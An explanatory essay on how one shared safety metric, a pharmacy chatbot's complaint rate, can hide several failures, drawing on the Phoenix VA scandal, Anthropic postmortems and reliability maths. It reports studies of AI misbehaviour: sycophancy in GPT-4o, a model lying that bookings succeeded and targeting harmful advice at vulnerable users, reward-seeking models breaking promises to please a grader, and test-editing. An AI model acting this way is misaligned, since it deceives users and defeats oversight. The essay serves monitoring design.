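| Billing | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Dosing | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The total falls by 0.3 while dosing complaints rise sevenfold, from 4 to 28 a month. This is masking, in which an improvement in one part of a total hides a deterioration in another. If the pharmacy had not halved billing complaints, the second month's rate would have been 5.2, and the alarm, its only warning about doses, would have gone off.

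The two changes could easily have one cause. The supplier of the underlying model might release a new version that explains invoices better and is less careful about medicines. The update would look like a success on the dashboard.

A rise in one type of complaint is also harder to distinguish from random variation in the total than in the count for that type. If complaints arrive independently of one another, a monthly count typically varies by about the square root of its average. The first month's total of 80 complaints would vary by about 9, and its dosing count of 4 by about 2. The 24 additional dosing complaints are therefore less than three times the usual variation in the total, but twelve times the usual variation in the dosing count. Someone reading only the total could attribute the rise to chance, although chance is a very implausible explanation for the rise in dosing complaints.

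### Division by usage, and why missing reports look like good news

A rise in reports may only mean that more people are using the product, and dividing by usage corrects for that. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005. Serious reports grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. Dividing by usage cannot rule out that doctors had become more willing to report reactions.

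The divisor can itself be wrong. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, estimated the loss of reports for two eye medicines by comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses marketed with reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively looked for them. An unopened bottle counts towards the doses marketed but can't cause a reaction, so it lowers the rate of voluntary reports.

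For the pharmacy, the equivalent would be a change in what counts as a conversation. If a redesign started a new conversation whenever a customer paused for ten minutes, and this doubled the monthly number to 400,000, the same 60 complaints would give a rate of 1.5 instead of 3. It would then take more than 200 complaints, instead of 101, to set off the alarm for any of the five assumptions. Automated traffic from search engines or price-comparison sites would have the same effect if the software counted it as conversations.

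A complaint rate also falls when reports go missing, and nobody can tell from the rate alone whether reports are missing or harm has fallen. If the complaint form breaks, the software shows a rate of zero for 200,000 conversations, which might make someone suspicious. Partial losses are more dangerous because the resulting rate can look normal. In the month when all five assumptions fail together, there are 110 complaints in 220,000 conversations, a rate of 5 per 10,000. If 40% of those complaints come by email and the mailbox import has stopped working, only 66 are counted and the rate is 3.0, the same as in an ordinary month.

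Lost complaints can go unnoticed because a low count is the good result. Suppose the pharmacy instead had a pharmacist check 500 answers a month and measured the share of the 500 confirmed as correct. Lost records would then lower the score, and someone would ask why. With complaints, the pharmacy has to check separately that reports are still arriving.

People make the same mistake when they read documents. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites an assessment of clinical trial articles in six leading medical journals. Of those articles, 27.1% gave no information on severe adverse events and 47.4% gave none on patients who withdrew because of one. A reader could easily take an article that lists no severe events as evidence that there were none. The paper warns that reports with too little detail give doctors and patients "a false sense of security".

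### The threshold, the reader and the search for a cause

A threshold applies to the rate over a particular period, and a long period can hide a short emergency. If the pharmacy leaks customers' data for three days and 30 people complain, it gets about 12 complaints on each of those days instead of 2. The daily rate is about 18 per 10,000, but the monthly rate is only 4.5, which is below the threshold of 5. Someone might also raise the threshold to 7 before Christmas because late parcels keep setting off the alarm, probably without considering that this makes dangerous answers harder to detect.

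When the alarm does go off, 31 combinations of failed assumptions could explain it, as could harmless causes such as late parcels. The person reading it will probably suspect whatever caused the last few alarms. If that was late parcels, they will call the courier first while the assistant continues to give wrong doses.

Anthropic had to solve a problem of this kind in 2025, when three faults in the systems that run its models overlapped. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives this sequence:

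- On 5 August, the routing system began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests.
- On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to corrupt some output. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained syntax errors.
- On 25 and 26 August, changes to the software that picks each next word exposed a hidden compiler bug, which sometimes made the most probable word unavailable.
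- On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the routing fault much worse. It peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on 31 August.

Users reported degraded and inconsistent answers, but Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. An evaluation that scores only the final result would miss a mistake that Claude recovers from, but that mistake may well annoy a user who sees it happen.

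The first fault may have gone unnoticed for so long because it affected few requests at first. If one affected request in 100 led to a complaint, a fault in 0.8% of requests would add only 0.8 complaints per 10,000 requests, while a fault in 16% would add 16. The one-in-100 rate is invented, but the share of affected requests did rise twentyfold. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change because it had no clear way to match user reports to recent infrastructure changes.

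The reports also contradicted one another. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request to Anthropic's programming tool go to the wrong server. The fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one customer could get a long run of poor answers while another got none. Because three faults produced different symptoms at different rates, the combined reports looked like random deterioration. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A pharmacy would need similar limits on medical information and would face the same difficulty.

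Anthropic rolled back the output corruption on 2 September, eight days after it began. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after that fault appeared but only six days after the spike in reports. The compiler bug took the longest to identify. On 12 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company was still adding Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second issue. Ten minutes later it announced that it had identified the root causes and put mitigations in place.

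The episode also supports keeping a broad metric. User reports revealed a problem that targeted tests had missed, and Anthropic concluded that "we also need continuous signal from users". However, the reports did not identify the problem's three causes.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems, but a similar problem occurred the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the model's default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it released a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made the model forgetful. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model worse at programming.

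Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. For the instruction about short answers, one evaluation in a broader set eventually showed a 3% drop in performance.

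These faults were in Claude Code and related products, whereas the 2025 faults were in the underlying servers, so the recurrence does not prove that the earlier remedies failed. Anthropic says it could find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. The pharmacy's complaints contain the same kind of detail. A customer who writes that the chat contradicted the leaflet in the box has nearly identified the failed assumption, but that message counts the same in the complaint rate as one about a late parcel.

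## What happens when people or models optimise the metric

A broken mailbox import lowers the pharmacy's complaint rate by accident, but people also lower it deliberately once something they want depends on it. Suppose the pharmacy ties its customer-service manager's bonus to the complaint rate, and the manager offers a small voucher to anyone who closes the complaint form without sending it. If half accept, the rate in an ordinary month drops from 3 to 1.5 per 10,000 conversations. In the month when all five assumptions fail together, which has 220,000 conversations, the pharmacy receives 55 complaints instead of 110. That is 2.5 per 10,000, lower than the rate in an ordinary month before the vouchers.

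A narrow metric would limit the damage. If the bonus depended on how many sampled answers match the leaflets, the manager could cheat by sampling easy questions, and the pharmacy would lose its only check on whether answers match the leaflets. It would still find out about a data leak or a failing filter if it monitored those separately. With the shared metric, one voucher scheme weakens the check on all five assumptions. Broad metrics are probably also more likely to end up in a bonus formula, because managers want a few familiar numbers that measure many things.

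### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about monetary policy, where relationships that looked stable in past data stopped holding when the authorities relied on them. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. His examples included police clearance rates and school achievement tests.

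Under Goodhart's law, once people or models optimise the complaint rate, the pharmacy can no longer infer safety from a low rate. Under Campbell's law, pressure to lower the rate can also make the service less safe. These results can come about in three ways.

People can change what gets reported. The vouchers do this: customers come to the same harm as before, and fewer of them complain.

They can also change their work to improve the metric. A product team that wanted fewer complaints could delete the line advising customers to ask a pharmacist, since pharmacists prompt some of the complaints. The complaint rate would fall and the support desk would still count every complaint correctly, but the pharmacy would have removed a safeguard.

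Finally, developers can train a system on the measure. If the pharmacy trains its assistant to draw fewer complaints, training will favour accurate answers but also wrong answers that customers don't recognise as wrong, even if nobody intends this. Testing ten versions of the assistant and keeping the one with the fewest complaints has a weaker form of the same effect.

### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

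The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. In February 2014 a whistleblower alleged that 40 patients of its Phoenix, Arizona, system had died while waiting for appointments. The system's director had made access to primary care her "Wildly Important Goal" for 2013, and posters around the hospital showed each clinic's progress.

The VA usually calculated a wait from the patient's "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. For new patients it also counted from the day a scheduler created the appointment or put the patient on the official electronic waiting list. Staff entered all these dates. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) drew on interviews with 79 employees involved in scheduling. Thirty said they had used the wrong desired date,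 which made the wait appear to be zero days. Eleven said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or had been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date. Twenty-eight described printouts of patients' details that staff kept in their desks for days or weeks before booking an appointment or adding the patient to the list.

The inspectors also randomly sampled completed appointments and looked in the records for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. The last row of the table covers 226 new patients and comes from their interim report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014).

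| Measure | Hospital's figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care patients seen within 7 days of desired date, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| Average wait of new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |

These samples leave out everyone who was still waiting. The interim report identified about 1,700 veterans who wanted a primary care appointment but were not on the official list. About 1,100 had asked for one when they enrolled, 400 had phoned a helpline, and 200 had referrals from other parts of the hospital, such as the emergency department. Three separate processes had broken down, and the waiting-time figures could not reflect any of these cases because the hospital had not started counting these patients' waits. The final report put the total at more than 3,500.

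The inspectors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 who had clinically significant delays linked to access or scheduling. Six of the 28 had died, but the inspectors could not establish that poor or late care had caused the deaths.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Summary of Investigation* (2017), which reports a later investigation with the FBI, confirmed that low-level scheduling staff had manipulated appointment data from about autumn 2012 until May 2014. But after 292 interviews and a review of about a million emails and other files, the investigators found no evidence of a coordinated scheme by management. They blamed poor training, miscommunication, bad habits that had long been widespread in the VA, and a metric that staff and managers often misunderstood. They also found no link between the false desired dates and the delays caused by the badly run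 waiting list.

Money mattered less than early accounts suggested. The access figures made up only about 8% of the director's rating for 2013, though she had received an award of $8,495 and a 1.5% pay rise, both of which the VA later withdrew. Schedulers still told the inspectors in 2014 that they had felt pressure to meet the goals.

A goal can distort a metric even without a conspiracy. From mid-2013, the hospital aimed to see at least 40% of new patients within 14 days of creating their appointment. One scheduling assistant told investigators that she was allowed to book a patient from the waiting list only if she could find a slot within two weeks. She left the others on the list, so each appointment she created counted as a short wait.

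A software fault also made the hospital look better. One faulty record stopped 1,046 waiting-list entries from reaching the VA's central database between May 2013 and May 2014. A VA technician thought it unlikely that anyone in Phoenix had caused this on purpose. Officials who relied on the central data would have seen too short a list, with no way to tell whether the cause was an accident or manipulation.

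In July 2013, a program analyst at the hospital objected to an email celebrating the goal's success, because patients waited 6 to 20 weeks before anyone created their appointment. An ethics consultation then recommended publishing the number of people on the waiting list alongside the good news. The hospital did not publish the number at that time, saying that some clinics were still introducing the list.

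### Rewards for low injury rates

Many companies reward low injury rates, as Transocean did with its executives' bonuses. Some also reward workers, for example with a prize for a team that goes a month without a recordable injury. If one worker then reports a cut hand, the whole team loses the prize. This gives workers a reason not to report injuries, though it is harder to prove that they report fewer as a result.

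The US Government Accountability Office estimated in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that 22% of American manufacturers had programmes that rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries or illnesses. Experts and industry officials told the office that such programmes may discourage reporting, but the office found little research and no conclusive evidence of an effect.

Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, surveyed industrial workers who did similar tasks. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, although 30% said that one had cost them working time or restricted their duties, which would normally make it recordable. Interviews with managers suggested that the goal of having no reported injuries created barriers to reporting, while workers mentioned fear of reprisal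 and the belief that pain was a normal part of the job. The study can't separate the effect of the goal from these other reasons. Company records alone could not have revealed the under-reporting, because they don't include the unreported cases.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

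OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so the size of that effect is unknown.

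Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, and these generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new model and compared the results with the old model's. Those users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call".

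OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. User approval therefore served both as a training signal and as evidence for release, which can make the tests less informative. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of good updates and 20% of bad ones pass an A/B test, so a pass multiplies the odds that an update is good by 4. If training has already pushed every update towards what users approve of, perhaps 90% of good updates and 75% of bad ones pass. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the company learns almost nothing new, however many users take part.

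The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped expose the problem after release, although the same kind of evidence had supported releasing the model.

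OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That remedy would still train the model on user approval, measured over a longer period. In its second account, OpenAI also planned to use evidence that does not come from user approval. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

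### Models that learn whom to please

An experiment published five months before the GPT-4o update produced more extreme behaviour under controlled conditions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

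In one setting, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always returned an error. The simulated users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. During training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lies mostly stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

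In another setting, users asked for therapy-like advice, and only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave them harmful advice, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the untrained model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

At the pharmacy, 2% of 200,000 monthly conversations would be 4,000. If the assistant learned which customers dislike calling a pharmacist and told them they didn't need to, those customers would be pleased and complaints would go down, even though the assumption about pharmacists would be failing for the people who most depended on it.

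The model in these experiments was pleasing users, but developers also train models on the scores of automated graders. A model trained this way may learn to pursue the grader's approval in general instead of the aims behind the grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor used after release, so the result applies directly to field metrics.

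Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimises for a high score behaves the same as one that optimises for doing the job well whenever the grader rewards good work. To separate the two, the researchers changed what the models had learned about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training, from different stages of a single training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

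Both copies then attempted a programming task that required a certain file-editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise nearly ten times as often when its documents described a different grader, so someone who saw only the 9% might overestimate its honesty. In a separate comparison of coding styles across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

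The researchers also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the model that cheated shifted by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points before similar training and 15 points after it.

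The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in other ways. The method sometimes failed its own check, because a model the researchers had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but unproven.

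If the finding holds more widely, a developer can't treat good scores on several graded tests as separate evidence, because one tendency in the model could produce all of them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, warns that a reward-seeking model may score highly on alignment evaluations and then generalise badly where nobody is grading. A model that can detect monitoring might also behave well only when monitored.

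### When a target can still serve as a warning

Targets can improve what they measure, so these problems don't mean that organisations should stop setting them. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England, where the government set waiting-time targets and punished hospitals that missed them, with Scotland, which did not adopt that policy. They found that the policy reduced the proportion of people in England who waited a long time for planned treatment.

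Part of the progress in Phoenix was real. The hospital tracked how many days ahead a clinic's third open appointment was, since the first two might only be free because of cancellations. In late 2012 this figure fell from 231 days to about 129, because the hospital moved new patients who had been booked more than 90 days ahead to earlier dates. Between February and May 2013 it fell again, from 111 days to about 18. During those months the hospital was introducing the electronic waiting list, and schedulers admitted holding back new patients' requests instead of booking them. By August the figure was down to about 12 days, with around 1,200 veterans on the waiting list. In 2017 the VA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that doctors or other providers had manipulated this metric, but it was still misleading, because both falls looked like progress and only the first got patients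 seen sooner.

A metric can serve as both a target and a warning if people under pressure to improve it have no easier way to do so than fixing the thing it measures. Suppose a pharmacist outside the product team picks 500 answers at random each month and compares them with the leaflets. The team can then improve its score most easily by keeping the leaflets up to date. But it has many easier ways to lower the complaint rate than correcting its answers, including offering vouchers, speeding up deliveries and making the answers more reassuring.

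The easiest way to lower the complaint rate can change, so the pharmacy would also need an occasional measurement that nobody is rewarded for, like the inspectors' samples in Phoenix. It could phone 200 random customers each quarter, ask whether they had a problem with an answer, and check how many of those who did had complained. If that share dropped from one in five to one in twenty after the bonus began, the complaint rate would no longer work as a warning, even if the service had improved in other ways.

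Gaming is harder to guard against when a model is trained on a metric than when people are paid for it, because training can raise the metric in an easier way that no one on the team thought of. This is a reason to keep some metrics out of training. Williams and colleagues' results suggest also checking the answers themselves, especially those given to small groups of users, because the average over all users can stay normal even when those answers are bad.

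The pharmacy could still reward its support team for reducing complaints about late parcels, because its safety case doesn't depend on parcels. It would have to count those complaints separately. Staff might then be tempted to file a late parcel under "dosing", but this would raise the dosing count and cause a false alarm, which is much safer than missing a real dosing problem.

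## How much a shared metric raises the chance of missing several violations

A broken mailbox import, a hidden complaint form and a voucher scheme can each keep the pharmacy's complaint rate low no matter what happens to customers. In the calculations below, a metric is dead if it no longer responds to any violation, and live otherwise. Most real faults only weaken a metric, but the all-or-nothing case is easier to calculate, and partial faults can be added afterwards.

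### Three violations and a dead metric

Suppose three of the pharmacy's assumptions have failed. Each metric has a 10% chance of being dead, and a live metric always raises an alarm. In one arrangement, the complaint rate is the only metric for all three assumptions. In the other, each assumption has its own metric, and the metrics go dead independently.

The shared metric misses either nothing or everything, so the expected number of missed violations is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. With separate metrics, the pharmacy misses each violation with probability 0.1, and the expected number is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1, which is also 0.3. The averages are equal but the distributions are not:

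| Violations missed | Shared metric | Three separate metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1³ = 0.001 |

The shared metric is 100 times as likely as the separate metrics to miss all three violations. But it misses at least one only 10% of the time, compared with 27% for the separate metrics, so a manager who counts only how often a system misses any violation would prefer the shared metric.

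Some of the pharmacy's assumptions back each other up, so missing several violations together can do more harm than the sum of the harms from missing each alone. A dangerous dose reaches a customer when the filter lets it through and the customer doesn't ask a pharmacist. If the pharmacy learns of either failure, it can switch off dosing answers until it has repaired both. It misses both failures with probability 0.1 if they share a metric and 0.01 if they don't. If three missed violations did exactly three times the harm of one, the expected harm would be the same under both arrangements.

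The figures in the table do not depend on why the assumptions failed, because the calculation starts after the violations have happened. They would be the same if the supplier's new model broke all three assumptions overnight.

### What the pharmacy can infer from a silence

In practice the pharmacy knows only that no alarm has gone off, not how many assumptions have failed. Suppose that in some period each of the five assumptions fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that the shared metric is dead from the start with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a live metric catches every violation and never raises a false alarm. The earlier estimates showed that the complaint rate is much less reliable than this, but assuming a perfect live metric isolates the effect of sharing.

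1. A live metric stays silent only if all five assumptions hold, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.590.
2. The shared metric is silent if it is dead (0.1) or if it is live and nothing has failed (0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531). The total is 0.631.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the metric is dead after a silence is 0.1 / 0.631 = 0.158, or about 16%.
4. A dead metric gives no information about the assumptions, so they fail with their original probabilities. Exactly three fail with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, and all five with probability 0.00001. The sum is 0.00856.
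5. The chance of three or more violations after a silence is therefore 0.158 × 0.00856 = 0.00136, or about 0.14%.

With five separate metrics, each is silent if its assumption holds (probability 0.9) or if the assumption has failed and the metric is dead (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If a metric is silent, the probability that its assumption has failed is 0.01 / 0.91 = 0.011. If all five are silent, the chance that three or more assumptions have failed is about 10 × 0.011³ × 0.989², or 0.0013%.

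Three or more hidden violations are thus about 100 times as likely with the shared metric. The chance of at least one hidden violation is similar either way, at 6.5% for the shared metric and 5.4% for the separate ones. With the shared metric, the pharmacy is therefore wrong to feel safe only slightly more often, but when it is wrong, it is much more likely to be missing several violations at once.

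The third step also shows that a silence is evidence against the metric. A dead metric is always silent, while a live one is silent only 59% of the time, so a silence makes it more likely that the metric is dead. The effect grows with the number of assumptions, because a live metric that watches many of them should rarely have nothing to report:

| Assumptions watched | Chance that a live metric is silent | Chance that a silent metric is dead | Chance that a given assumption has failed, after a silence |
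|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 48% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% | 9.6% |

The last column shows that the more assumptions a safety case backs with one metric, the weaker the metric's silence is as evidence for each of them. Before the silence, the chance that the filter had failed was 10%. If the metric covers only the filter, its silence cuts that chance to 1.1%. If it also covers 49 other assumptions, its silence cuts the chance only to 9.6%.

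Silence over many periods makes it more likely that the metric is dead, just as silence across many assumptions does. If each of the five assumptions has an independent 10% chance of being violated in each period, a live metric stays silent for six periods with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, and the chance that the metric is dead rises to 72%.

A long silence may also mean that the assumptions are sturdier than the pharmacy thought. If each one fails with probability 1% instead of 10%, a live metric is silent 95% of the time, and one silence raises the chance that it is dead only from 10% to 10.5%. The pharmacy can't tell from this calculation whether the metric is dead or its estimate of the failure rate was too high, but it can't both expect regular violations and treat years of silence as reassuring.

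### When live metrics also miss violations

Suppose that a live metric has a sensitivity *s* below 1 and misses each violation independently. It stays silent with probability (1 − 0.1*s*)⁵. After that silence, the formula in the first section gives a probability of 0.1(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.1*s*) that a given assumption has failed. Averaging over dead and live metrics gives the shared column below. A separate metric is dead a tenth of the time, so its overall sensitivity is 0.9*s*, and the same formula gives the other column.

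| Sensitivity of a live metric | Three or more violations after silence, shared | The same, separate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.0013% | 104 |
| 0.9 | 0.13% | 0.0086% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.23% | 0.17% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 1.0 |

The hundredfold difference requires almost perfect metrics. At a sensitivity of 0.5, sharing adds about 30% to the risk, and at 0.1 it adds almost nothing, because even live metrics miss nearly all violations. Under the earlier guesses, no single violation set off the pharmacy's alarm, so the pharmacy would gain very little from splitting its complaint rate into five equally insensitive metrics. Raising the shared metric's sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the risk by a factor of 5, and then giving each assumption its own metric cuts it by a further factor of 15.

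The table probably understates how much sharing raises the risk at moderate sensitivities, because it treats misses by a live metric as independent. A hidden complaint link, for example, lowers reporting of every kind of harm at once. Suppose a metric is never completely dead, but its sensitivity is either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If one metric backs all five assumptions, the chance of three or more violations after a silence is 0.39%. If each assumption has its own metric and their sensitivities vary independently, the chance is 0.13%. Sharing triples the risk even though the average sensitivity is 0.5 in both cases.

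### Two indicators on one assumption

The separate metrics above failed independently, but real indicators may not. Reliability engineers have a standard way to account for dependent failures in two components that do the same job, and it also applies to two indicators that monitor the same assumption.

Let *q* be the probability that an indicator is dead. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that also take out its redundant partner. So an indicator dies from a cause it shares with its partner with probability β*q*, and from a cause of its own with probability (1 − β)*q*. Both indicators are dead if the shared cause has struck, or if each has died from its own cause:

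P(both dead) ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

With *q* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the first term is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the second is 0.08² = 0.0064, so the total is about 0.026. If the indicators were independent, it would be 0.1² = 0.01. Put another way, if the pharmacy discovers that one indicator is dead, the chance that the other is dead too is 26%, not 10%. (The formula ignores the tiny chance that both kinds of failure occur at once.)

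In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the model to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and call it perhaps the most widely used across industries. Engineers obtain β from expert judgement, field data or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from 0.1% for the best answers to 30% for the worst.

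| β | Chance that both indicators are dead, if *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 |
| 0.3 | 0.035 |
| 1 (the same metric twice) | 0.100 |

These checklists cover factors such as the physical separation of devices and give no value for a complaint rate paired with a pharmacist's sample, so the 0.2 used here is an illustration. Even for hardware, Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the IEC questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores.

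The formula still shows how the risk changes as indicators are added or improved. A third indicator with the same shared cause would reduce the second term to 0.08³, or about 0.0005, but leave the first at 0.02, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component. The total would fall only from 0.026 to 0.021, and adding more indicators could never bring it below 0.02. The shared cause also matters more when the indicators are more reliable. With *q* = 0.01, the chance that both are dead is about 0.0021, which is 20 times the figure for independent indicators, compared with 2.6 times at *q* = 0.1.

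Engineers usually average the formula over time, since a component that nobody has tested lately is more likely to be dead. If hidden failures occur at a rate λ and a perfect test finds them at intervals of τ, the average for two components is approximately

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2.

A single component is then dead for an average fraction λτ/2 of the time, so λτ = 0.2 corresponds to *q* = 0.1. With β = 0.2, the two terms are 0.0085 and 0.02, which total 0.029. This is slightly more than 0.026 because both components are most likely to be dead just before a test. Testing twice as often cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to half, so the total falls to 0.012. Among the options here, only lowering β or testing more often reduces the shared term without improving the individual indicators.

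### Two arguments for one claim

Safety engineers also ask how much a second argument adds to the first when both support the same claim. The question applies to indicators too, because an indicator that hasn't been triggered is also an argument. For example, a complaint rate that has stayed below 5 shows that the filter works, assuming customers complain about dangerous doses. A second indicator helps only if it doesn't depend on the same assumption.

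Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, call each such argument a leg. Confidence is someone's subjective probability that the claim is true, and doubt is 1 minus confidence. In their example, a plant's protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. That gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, if the tests represent real use. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the tests represent real use, and treat the claim as false if they don't, their doubt rises from 0.01 to about 0.02 (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01). Further testing can shrink only the first term.

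A second leg is meant to reduce the second term. Suppose that each of two legs leaves a doubt of 0.1 even if its assumption is true, and that each assumption is false with probability 0.1. One leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, so confidence is 81%. Let *r* be the probability that both assumptions are false. With probability 1 − *r* at least one leg stands and the doubt is 0.1, and otherwise the claim counts as false. The doubt with two legs is therefore 0.1(1 − *r*) + *r*:

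| Probability that both assumptions are false | Doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (they always fail together) | 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19 | 81% |
| 0.05 | 0.095 + 0.05 = 0.145 | 85.5% |
| 0.01 (as if independent) | 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109 | 89.1% |

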